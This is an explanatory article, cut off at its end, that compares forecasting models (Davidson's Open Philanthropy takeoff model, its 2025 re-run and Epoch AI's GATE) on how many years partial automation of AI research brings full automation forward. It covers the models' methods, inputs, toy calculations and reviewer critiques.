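# How many years partial automation of AI research brings forward full automation: the estimates of different models compared

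## What is being estimated, and how a model can estimate it

AI research is the work of finding better ways to build AI systems. It involves thinking up ideas, writing code, running experiments on large clusters of chips and working out what the results mean. This work is already partially automated, meaning that AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the share of research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

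Partial automation creates a feedback loop in which AI takes over some research tasks, research goes faster, and better AI arrives sooner and takes over more tasks. This loop is already running in at least one company. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

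AI that can do all of AI research should therefore arrive earlier than it would if human researchers worked without AI's help. Since 2023, forecasters have built several quantitative models to estimate how much earlier, and the results range from months to most of a decade.

### Two runs of one model

Nobody can observe a world in which AI gives researchers no help, so modellers have to simulate one. They run the same model twice, changing only whether AI speeds up research. In the ordinary run, AI capability rises and speeds up research. In the feedback-off run, capability still rises but research gains nothing from it. The number of years brought forward is the full-automation date in the feedback-off run minus the date in the ordinary run. If the two dates are 2040 and 2036, partial automation has brought full automation forward by four years.

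"Full automation" means that AI can do all of some stated body of work. Modellers have chosen different bodies of work, so an estimate of the years brought forward means little without its endpoint. The 2023 takeoff model from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, ends when AI could readily take over all cognitive tasks in the economy, including the mental part of a plumber's job. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has a much narrower endpoint as one of its main ones, which is AI that can replace the whole coding staff of an AI company.

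The comparison case without AI help also needs a definition, because AI already helps researchers. Here, human-only time means how long the remaining progress would take if AI gave researchers no more help than it does today. Suppose today's AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Then 20 years of human-only time would be 24 years with no AI at all, and a modeller who removed all AI help would report a saving four years larger. The two baselines are easy to confuse. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of the AI Futures Model, drops an approximation that equated today's pace of progress with the pace without AI. Because AI already adds to the pace, the approximation would have made the forecasts too early.

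### Measuring the distance

Most of the models measure the distance to full automation in effective compute, which is the physical computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If a company trains on three times as many FLOP, with algorithms that need half as many for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. Open Philanthropy splits physical computing power into the money a developer spends and the FLOP each dollar buys. Effective compute is then the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

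The modeller then assigns to each level of effective compute a share of tasks that AI can do. In its model, Open Philanthropy calls the increase in effective compute needed to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% the effective FLOP gap. Full automation corresponds to a particular level of effective compute, and the forecast is the time it takes to reach that level.

Splitting effective compute into factors matters because AI help improves some factors sooner than others. Chan and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can go into use almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Some modellers assume that AI speeds up only the software. In Open Philanthropy's model, AI also speeds up chip design and the wider economy, which then spends more on training.

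A weakness of effective compute as a measure is that it depends on how capability is tested. One algorithm is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same capability with half the compute, but different tests of "the same capability" give different amounts of effective compute. Partly for this reason, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* now displays a capability index by default, and it describes the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability as "increasingly fraught".

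### From automated tasks to faster research

The simplest rule for calculating how much automation speeds up work is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job gets done 1/(1−f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks.

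Amdahl's law assumes that the tasks come in fixed proportions, so that extra code is worthless without extra ideas to go with it. Real research is probably less rigid. A team with unlimited coding labour can try ten mediocre ideas where it would once have agonised over one good one. Economists represent this with a task-based production function. If q is the amount of work that goes into a task, then

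output = (average over all tasks of q^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is the substitution parameter. It sets how far plentiful work on automated tasks can make up for scarce work on the others. The lower it is, the more the scarce tasks hold everything back.

Suppose AI automates half the tasks and people move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. If AI only matches that increase on its own half, output doubles, which is the gain Amdahl's law predicts and the minimum here. If AI labour on the automated half becomes unlimited, output rises further, to a maximum of 1/(1−f) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ times its original level, where f is the share of tasks automated. Open Philanthropy's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the power 3 and the maximum 8. At ρ = −2 the maximum is only 2.8, and as ρ falls without limit the maximum approaches 2 and Amdahl's law becomes exact.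 At ρ = 0 or above there is no maximum.

With a finite speed-up, the results differ less, but still enough to matter. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applies the function to two kinds of work, coding and everything else, and assumes that researchers originally spend half their time on each. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and nothing else, a researcher's output under his formula rises to 1.8 times its original level with no substitution, 2.5 times at Open Philanthropy's value of ρ, and 3.2 times at ρ = 0. Open Philanthropy describes its evidence on these bottlenecks as only weakly relevant.

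### More workers or faster workers

Uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies output. It can be parallel or serial, and the two differ a good deal in value. A parallel uplift of 4 is as useful as having four times as many researchers, while a serial uplift of 4 is as useful as having the same researchers do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

Making researchers faster (serial uplift) speeds up research more than increasing their number by the same factor, because colleagues duplicate one another's work and many steps have to wait for earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, build it, test it and then repeat the process. One simple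 conversion takes the square root of the increase in staff, so four times the staff is equivalent to the same staff working twice as fast. A survey answer of "4x" could therefore mean either four times the staff or the same staff working four times as fast.

Faster researchers still need compute to run their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, named after an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, estimates how a serial uplift of 4 would affect AI progress. It models research speed as serial uplift to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. With experiment compute unchanged, a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast. But only about two thirds of AI progress comes from research on algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't enlarge, so overall progress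 is about 1.75 times as fast.

The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, the same fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3 or 2.1.

### Diminishing returns

Research tends to get harder as it goes on. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research effort, λ says how much a rise in effort adds to progress, and β says how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Averaging published estimates from three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At those values, each doubling of software quality calls for about 65% more research effort just to keep the growth rate where it was. The uncertainty is large. The ratio λ/β comes out near 1.4, but the 90% intervals for the separate subfields stretch from about 0.4 to 3.2.

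In this equation, a one-off uplift from partial automation brings later progress forward by only months. Suppose that human effort grows just fast enough to keep software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the actual pace, and that AI then permanently doubles research effort. Progress speeds up at first, but the remaining improvements get harder sooner, and the growth rate drifts back to where it started. Software ends up about 1.4 doublings ahead, a lead of roughly six months that never grows beyond that. To bring a distant date forward by years, the uplift has to keep rising as AI improves.

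A model that omits diminishing returns will estimate a much larger effect from the same uplift. The AI Futures Project found this fault in its earlier timelines model, published with the AI 2027 scenario. In that model, a lasting twofold uplift would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever.

### A toy calculation

A small calculation shows how these pieces turn into years. Let T be the human-only time to full automation. Let the research speed multiplier start at 1 today and rise exponentially with distance covered, reaching M at the end. When a fraction x of the distance lies behind, progress runs at M^x times the human-only pace. Adding up the time for each small step gives

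time needed = T × (1 − 1/M) / ln M

For M = 4 the factor is 0.54, so covering the distance takes a little over half as long. The average speed-up is well below fourfold because the multiplier is near its low end for most of the calendar time. The first half of the distance takes two thirds of the total time.

That assumes AI speeds up everything that drives progress. If only half of progress comes from research that AI speeds up, and the other half, such as larger training runs, continues at its old pace, the factor for M = 4 rises to 0.68. The table gives the years saved for two values of T.

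| Final multiplier M | Share of progress AI speeds up | Time needed, as a fraction of T | Years saved if T = 20 | Years saved if T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 0.72 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | half | 0.83 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | all | 0.54 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | half | 0.68 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | all | 0.39 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | half | 0.52 | 9.6 | 1.4 |

With M = 4, the same feedback saves between six and nine years when full automation is 20 human-only years away, and between twelve and seventeen months when it is three years away. Two forecasters who agree on how much AI helps research can therefore report savings that differ by a factor of six or seven because one of them thinks full automation is closer. Moving from M = 4 to M = 10, a very large disagreement about AI's usefulness, changes the savings by much less.

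The toy model overstates the time saved. In a real feedback-off run, later years bring more researchers and chips, and a run that finishes early has had less time to gain them. Some of the progress that the toy model treats as a fixed distance therefore has to come from elsewhere. The multiplier M applies to the speed of research after accounting for compute bottlenecks. With Redwood Research's preferred exponents and no extra experiment compute, M = 4 requires staff to work about twelve times as fast.

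### Two other quantities that look similar

Forecasts about automated AI research often report the interval between partial and full automation, which many writers call takeoff speed. A shorter interval can mean a later date for full automation. Suppose full automation is 20 human-only years away, and AI starts to help when ten of those years remain, with the multiplier then climbing from 1 to 4. The interval lasts 5.4 years, and full automation arrives after 15.4. If AI instead starts to help when only five human-only years remain, the interval shrinks to 2.7 years, but full automation arrives after 17.7 because researchers have to do more of the work without help. Open Philanthropy finds the same trade-off in its full model. With the requirements for full automation held fixed, a wider gap between useful AI and complete AI makes takeoff slower and the final date earlier.

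Other work concerns what happens after AI research is fully automated. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if returns to research stay at the central estimates and no other bottleneck appears. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether the first systems able to automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, using a fixed stock of chips. This work shares much of its mathematics with the models of partial automation, but the acceleration it describes comes after full automation, so it cannot make full automation arrive sooner.

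## Open Philanthropy's 2023 takeoff model

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for Open Philanthropy to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. Epoch AI, whose GATE model draws on some of the same earlier work, wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the model's website, which has a "playground" where anyone can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes.

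Davidson started from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Bio Anchors combines an estimate of how much compute would be enough to train human-level AI with projections for algorithms, chip prices and spending. In those projections, better AI does not speed up later progress. In Davidson's model, progress depends on how much research people and AI do, and AI gradually takes over that research. Bio Anchors can therefore serve as a rough baseline in which AI does not speed up its own development, although the two forecasts differ in other ways.

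The endpoint is AI that could "readily automate" all cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full write-up, requires that employers could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority, and that the world has enough chips to run AI in place of every human worker on the task. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI can readily automate email only once the available chips could produce more than a billion equally good emails a day. The forecast date is when full automation becomes possible, which could be years before it happens.

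### One time step

The simulation moves forward in short steps and repeats the same calculation in each. In one step, for example, the world's largest training run reaches 10^32 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2020 algorithms.

Davidson's best guess is that AI trained on that much effective compute can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. The program then checks whether the world has enough chips to run this AI at the necessary scale. The world nearly always has enough, because training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. With the best-guess inputs, by the time anyone trains AI that can perform every cognitive task, there are enough chips to run about ten trillion copies of it.

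Automation then feeds into three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets them out in full. Each depends on capital, human labour, effective compute for running AI, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. In the model, people whose tasks AI has automated move immediately to the remaining tasks.

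The software research done in this step adds to a running total. Davidson fitted the relationship between research and results to past data and found that each doubling of the total yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of the total for hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, but that total was growing by only about 5% a year when he wrote.

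Higher GDP increases spending on training. If automation raises world economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. The program multiplies the new values for software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get a larger training run, which raises the share of automated tasks. The next step starts from these results.

Davidson assumes research is a little easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which strengthens this loop. When AI can do 20% of tasks in general, it might already be able to do 40% of those in research. The need for capital weakens the loop, because machines and equipment do a fixed share of the tasks in each production function and AI can't take these over. In software research, the equivalent is compute for experiments. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI labour with no extra capital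 would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

Human investment also grows faster once AI could automate 6% of tasks, because investors "wake up" to its economic potential. Spending on hardware research then grows by about 17% a year instead of 4%, human effort in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%, and the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples each year until it hits a cap. Davidson counts all this as human investment, and it happens whether or not AI does any research. His estimate of the years saved therefore leaves out the speedup from impressive AI attracting more money.

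### The best-guess inputs

Davidson's best guess is that training a system capable of full automation takes 10^36 effective FLOP, meaning that experts in 2020 could have trained it with 10^36 FLOP and a few years to experiment. The largest training run at the time of his report used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less.

The effective FLOP gap, from 20% of tasks to 100%, covers the last four of these orders of magnitude. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible, and his evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, and if that relationship held for a brain ten times larger, one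 or two orders of magnitude of training compute might be enough. The gap could exceed five if AI can learn the easy 20% from tasks that last seconds but needs practice on tasks that last months to learn the rest. It could be narrow if fitting AI into part of a job is so awkward that companies hardly bother until it can do nearly everything.

With the substitution parameter at −0.5, automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by about 1.2 to 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating 75% multiplies it by about 4 to 60, depending on how plentiful AI labour is. Davidson expects AI labour in research to be plentiful because he assumes developers will soon devote up to a fifth of the world's compute to running AI that does software research.

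A one-off uplift still gives a fixed lead, but under Davidson's inputs it can be longer than the six months calculated in the previous section. If AI permanently doubles software research while human effort keeps growing by 25% a year, software progress comes forward by at most 2.8 years, the time human effort alone would take to double the running total of research. In hardware, where human effort grows by 17% a year, the same doubling eventually brings progress forward by about four years. A lasting uplift saves more time when human research grows slowly, which matters for the 2025 re-run of the model.

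### Six years from earlier AI

Davidson estimates that AI systems that fall short of full automation bring it forward by about six years. This is his most direct estimate of the effect, and it covers software research, hardware research and the extra spending from higher GDP.

The estimate that partial automation brings full automation forward by about six years comes from a comparison with Bio Anchors, in which faster growth in training budgets accounts for about two more years. The two effects add up to eight years, but in Davidson's best-guess scenario full automation arrives only six years earlier than in Bio Anchors, because other parts of the model delay it. Davidson makes the comparison for three sets of inputs.

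| Effective FLOP for full automation | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors date | Date in Davidson's model | Shift listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

In the last row, Open Philanthropy lists the shift as eight years, but 2062 and 2050 are twelve years apart. The summary doesn't show which number is wrong. With either figure, the shift is larger when full automation is further away, as in the toy calculation in the previous section.

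The two dates in each row also refer to different endpoints. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which Davidson considers a lower bar than full automation. His comparison assumes that full automation takes ten times as much effective compute. If both dates were for full automation, the shifts would be larger.

Elsewhere in the summary, Davidson reports the results of 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he considered plausible. The median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors with the same assumptions about training requirements. AI's help with research accounts for only part of this ten-year difference, because the simulations also include higher maximum spending on training and a way to substitute thinking time for training. For example, a developer can have a model generate many answers and pick the best. In one test, OpenAI found that choosing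 among 100 solutions improved results on maths problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks that, with enough chips to run trillions of copies, longer thinking could cut the training needed for full automation by a factor of ten to a thousand. This substitution brings his best-guess date forward by about five years without anyone doing research faster.

The dates also depend on the version of the model. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045, and the playground's best-guess settings later gave 2040.

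### From twelve years to five

Davidson mainly studied the interval between automating 20% of tasks and automating 100%. In the full model, crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude takes about twelve years with rising human investment but no help from AI, and about five years with AI's help.

Davidson shows that a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same ratio. Let x be the share of the distance that remains, and suppose AI has automated everything else, so progress runs at 1/x times its original speed, as in Amdahl's law. At the original speed, the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. At speed 1/x, it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times shorter.

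The twelve-year interval comes from something close to a run with the feedback from AI to AI research turned off. If AI could automate 20% of tasks on the same date in both runs, full automation would come seven years earlier with AI's help, close to the six years in the comparison with Bio Anchors. In the simulations with varied inputs, the median interval is even shorter, at about three years, and the middle 80% of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

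### How much of this comes from research

The six-year figure combines the effects of faster research and higher GDP. Open Philanthropy's summary includes no run that switches off research automation but keeps the effect on GDP, so it gives no separate figure for research.

The growth rates shortly before full automation suggest that GDP accounts for a good part of the saving. Two years before it, the median simulation has software efficiency doubling every 1.2 years and world output doubling every 2.4 years. Human investment alone would double software efficiency about every 2.2 years, and an economy growing at its usual 3% takes about 23 years to double. Expressed as annual growth, AI adds about 27 percentage points to software and 26 to output. Spending on training follows output, so by then the economic channel is roughly as strong as the software channel. (The comparison is rough, because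 Davidson takes the median of each quantity separately.)

Davidson thinks these output growth rates are too high because the model has no delay between when AI is developed and when businesses adopt it. If adoption is slow, the saving would probably be smaller than six years, and most of it would come from research.

Another run, made for a different purpose, nearly switches off the research channel. The playground has a setting for the parallelisation penalty, an exponent that accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At its default of 0.7, doubling research effort speeds up research by 62%. Trent Kannegieter, in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, argues for a much harsher penalty and tries 0.1, at which doubling the effort adds only 7%. This delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. AI's work on research then counts for very little, while its effect on GDP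 remains. But the lower exponent also removes most of the benefit of adding human researchers, so the five-year delay reflects more than the loss of AI's help.

Kannegieter defends the harsher penalty by arguing that companies and governments competing over a lucrative and militarily important technology will keep secrets and duplicate each other's work, and that hype will attract investors who back bad projects. One reader replied that secrecy and ill-informed investors are common in other fields too, and that the change adds only two or three years under other settings. Kannegieter accepted that the five-year figure applies to the best-guess settings, but maintained the argument about hype.

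The same reader made a more basic objection. If coding is half of the research cycle and AI automates it, the same researchers work twice as fast. This speedup is serial, but the playground's penalty treats all of AI's help as parallel, so to that extent the model understates the time saved.

### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

This is because AI starts to help earlier when the gap is wider, as in the previous section's example. If full automation stays at 10^36 effective FLOP and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to six, the 20% milestone moves from 10^32 to 10^30, so AI starts to do substantial work when training runs are a hundred times smaller.

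In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter companion piece, Davidson quantifies this trade-off. Shortening the interval by two years delays full automation by about three, so the date on which AI can automate 20% of tasks comes about five years later. As long as the difficulty of full automation stays fixed, concerns about a sudden takeoff and an early one therefore apply to different scenarios.

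The size of the gap also affects milestones below 20%, in a way that is harder to justify. The model's code sets the distance between 5% and 100% automation at about 1.36 times the gap, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. In the hardest of the three scenarios in the table, full automation takes a thousand times as much compute as in the middle one, but 5% automation takes only about twice as much. AI therefore begins to help almost as early, but full automation takes far more compute after that, which accounts for much of the larger shift in that row.

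Suppose someone concludes that only the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought, so they raise the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 and keep the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32. The code then lowers the compute needed for 5% automation to about one-twelfth of its previous value, which evidence about the hardest tasks doesn't justify. With these inputs, the model would start the feedback too early and overstate the years saved.

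### Which inputs matter most

Davidson tested each input by moving it from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others at their best guesses. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect on the length of the interval, followed by the effective FLOP gap and the parallelisation penalty. The returns to software research and how much easier research is to automate than other work ranked next. The strength of bottlenecks from unautomated tasks ranked sixth, just ahead of the limit on replacing training with longer thinking.

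This ranking is for the interval, and the ranking for the years saved could be different. Changing an input, such as the gap, can shorten the interval but delay the final date. Davidson therefore warns that "aggressive" values for takeoff speed are sometimes conservative for the arrival date.

When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median interval fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. With the original distribution, one simulation in ten reaches full automation before 2030, and at least one in ten does not reach it by 2100.

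Changing one input at a time can also hide an input's importance, because it may matter little when the others are at their default values and a lot when they aren't. An invited reviewer makes this point in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* and asks for tests that average over the other inputs and tests of inputs in pairs. This matters for the savings from AI's help, which depend jointly on when AI starts to help, how much it helps and how far away the endpoint is.

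### The 2025 re-run

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 re-run of the model, changes two groups of inputs and moves the playground's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2028.

The first group of changes concerns the pace of progress. Epoch AI's data showed effective compute growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original settings. The physical compute used in training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. To reproduce the trend in algorithms, the re-run keeps Davidson's figure for the returns to research and assumes that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year. It also assumes faster growth in training budgets and hardware research. These changes alone bring full automation forward to late 2034.

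The second change lowers the effective compute required for full automation. The re-run assumes that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's inputs imply that going from 1% of tasks to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Full automation therefore takes about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, five thousand times less than Davidson's 10^36. On its own, this change moves the date to 2032.

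The 2.5% figure is the weak point. It rests partly on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, on which the best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human experts given four hours. It also rests on interviews in which AI researchers said they expected near-term automation to come mainly from software engineering. The re-run's write-up describes anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable and the number as hard to support with evidence. Davidson's definition requires the share of a researcher's salary that AI could replace, and scores on self-contained tasks don't measure that.

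The date by which AI can automate all tasks depends on such choices. It is the end of 2026 in the aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and around 2035 in the conservative one, with an average of 2030. The aggressive date has almost passed without full automation.

The shorter the distance to full automation, the fewer years partial automation saves. In the central scenario, AI would be capable of full automation by about 2030 even if earlier systems gave no help, and their help brings the date forward by only one to two years. The interval from 20% to 100% automation would last about four years at the trend rate of progress, and two to three with AI's help. In Davidson's original best guess, AI's help cut that interval from twelve years to five.

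The saving is smaller because full automation is closer, which gives AI less time to help, and because human-driven progress is much faster. When research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, they double in less than ten months, so if AI permanently doubles software research, it brings software forward by less than ten months. Under Davidson's original inputs, the same doubling brought it forward by up to 2.8 years.

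*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* builds its scenarios in spreadsheets with fixed growth rates and adds AI's contribution by hand, in roughly the last year before full automation. The estimate of one to two years therefore does not come from a clean run of the model with AI's feedback on research switched off, and it leaves out smaller gains in earlier years. In the central scenario, human researchers still do most of the work through 2027, and the pace of progress barely changes until AI automates more than 80% of research in 2028. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had already about doubled by late 2026, with much of the gain due to AI, which suggests that the scenario's speedup comes too late. The true saving under these inputs could be somewhat larger than the spreadsheets show.

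The re-run also replaced Davidson's relationship between effective compute and the share of tasks automated with a smoother one, which changed the date only slightly. This is some evidence that the date does not depend much on the shape of the curve, but the test did not cover the much larger changes in difficulty described above.

### Arguments for longer timelines

Apart from the parallelisation penalty, Kannegieter gives four reasons to expect full automation later than Davidson does. Three of them would slow AI progress with or without the feedback.

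Davidson's model leaves out training data, a limitation he lists himself. AI-generated text is spreading across the web, and models trained on it may get worse. Authors and publishers are also suing developers or withdrawing their work. Kannegieter grants that good synthetic data would ease the problem, but only if it represented the real world faithfully. Another reader thought developers already had more data and compute than their algorithms could exploit, so the next gains would come from better algorithms.

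Kannegieter also doubts that any amount of compute could give systems built on 2020 methods the common sense that many jobs require. This challenges a central assumption of Davidson's framework, that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed and never make possible something that was impossible before. But the supporting evidence is from 2023 and is now out of date. It includes GPT-4's score of 33% on a set of abstract puzzles on which people scored 91%. Within about a year, newer models matched human experts on the four-hour research tasks mentioned above.

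Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, would delay progress by about 20 months. The reader who was sceptical about data agreed that this was a risk but expected new American factories to reduce it after about five years.

Each of these delays would also push back full automation in the feedback-off run, so none of them implies that AI's help saves fewer years. A longer wait could even increase the years saved, because partially automated research would have more time to build up a lead.

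Kannegieter's argument about GDP implies that the feedback is weaker. A company may replace a worker with AI that does the job slightly worse because the AI is much cheaper. Output then grows by less than the share of automated tasks suggests, and GDP might rise by only 50% in practice when it doubles in the model. In reply to Davidson's comments, Kannegieter agreed that investors could make up for this by putting a larger share of GDP into AI. They have room to do so, but that would be their choice, and they could make it even if AI did no research.

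The missing delays are a more serious problem for the estimate of years saved. In the simulation, developers train and deploy new systems instantly, and displaced workers move to other tasks just as fast. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that growth can only become explosive if the delay between a discovery and its use shrinks towards zero, and asks Davidson to defend that assumption or model the delays. Davidson replies in part that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, where developers face fewer regulations and no wary customers. This reply justifies leaving delays out of the research channel better than it justifies leaving them out of the GDP channel. Davidson allows for such frictions in his final estimate of the interval, which is about 30% longer than in the simulations.

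The reviewer also thinks Davidson has probably underestimated the gap. Some of his evidence shows how AI improves within one field, such as the game of Go, but the gap depends on the difference between the easiest and hardest kinds of valuable work. AI had already passed the best humans in some fields and had barely started in others. Davidson also averages several estimates that are lower bounds, and it makes more sense to combine lower bounds by taking the largest. The reviewer suggests that language tasks alone might span more than four orders of magnitude, and that tasks requiring reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) might add more than four again.

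A wider gap would lengthen the interval. Full automation would come later if the hardest tasks are harder than Davidson thought, but earlier if the easiest tasks are easier, because AI would start to help sooner. In both cases partial automation would speed up research for longer before full automation, so it would save more years.

The same reviewer thinks there is a good chance that full automation will come much sooner than the model predicts. Davidson assumes that better algorithms multiply the value of each FLOP by the same amount at every scale, but the reviewer cites evidence that some improvements help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, which today's language models use. If the pattern continued from training runs of 10^24 FLOP to runs of 10^36, a single improvement of that kind would be worth about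 150 times more than Davidson's method implies. The model also leaves out sudden advances, such as a new way of prompting that makes existing systems far more capable. Davidson puts the chance of a large jump in progress around human level at about 6%.

The reviewer asked for the model to be tested against real data, for instance by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years. The growth figures in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* partly test the model's inputs. Effective compute had been growing about five times as fast as the original settings assumed, so on this point Davidson's forecast was too late.

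## Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) treats spending on AI as a choice, whereas in Davidson's model it follows rules fixed in advance. Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025 with an online playground and a technical paper, *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation*. The model covers the world economy, and much of the calculation works out how much that economy should invest in AI, given what AI would later produce.

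An imaginary "social planner", a standard device in economics, makes all the decisions. The planner tries to maximise a typical household's lifetime welfare, which depends on its consumption. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold. In each simulated year, the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, AI chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. No formula gives the best plan, so the program starts with a guess covering about 160 years and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction raises welfare.

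In GATE, full automation means AI can do every economically useful task, physical as well as cognitive. This is broader than Davidson's endpoint, but GATE doesn't include robots, and automating physical tasks in the model requires only more compute, as with all other tasks.

### From investment to automation and back

Spending on chips adds to a stock that loses 30% of its capacity each year. Rapid expansion is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build. At the default settings, adding half the existing stock within a year costs almost four times the ordinary price, and adding as much as already exists costs ten times the ordinary price.

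Effective compute is the chip stock multiplied by software efficiency. Better software increases the effective compute of every chip already installed, whereas hardware improvements apply only to new chips. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction and considers it critical.

Part of the effective compute goes into training, which GATE treats as one continuous run that keeps growing. The run starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure from Cotra's Bio Anchors. Letting AI think for longer can make up for 2.5 of the roughly eleven orders of magnitude between these two figures, so full automation becomes possible when the training run reaches 10^34 FLOP.

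In GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. That share stays constant until effective compute is about six orders of magnitude below the level needed for full automation, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. This range of six orders of magnitude is GATE's version of the effective FLOP gap.

The remaining compute runs AI workers. Replacing one person for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The model combines the work of people and AI through the same kind of production function as Davidson's model, with a default substitution parameter of −0.65. It then combines the result with ordinary capital to give world output. The planner divides up this larger output the next year, and the loop starts again.

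### The equations for research

Hardware efficiency H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips provides. Software efficiency S is the number of effective operations that each physical operation is worth. They grow as follows:

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × R_H^(λ_H)

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × R_S^(λ_S)

R_H and R_S are the dollars the planner spends each year on hardware and software research. λ sets how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ sets how quickly further progress gets harder. θ is a constant that makes the equations match the starting growth rates, 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software.

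A further factor slows both kinds of progress as they approach a ceiling. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. Once it is 100 times as efficient, which is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, it improves at half the speed the equation would otherwise give.

The default λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. Epoch AI gets this λ by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. The 0.4 is an estimate of how progress responds to more research labour, based loosely on the chess program Stockfish. The 0.35 is an adjustment because extra money partly pushes up the price of research instead of buying more of it.

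### Whether AI does any of the research

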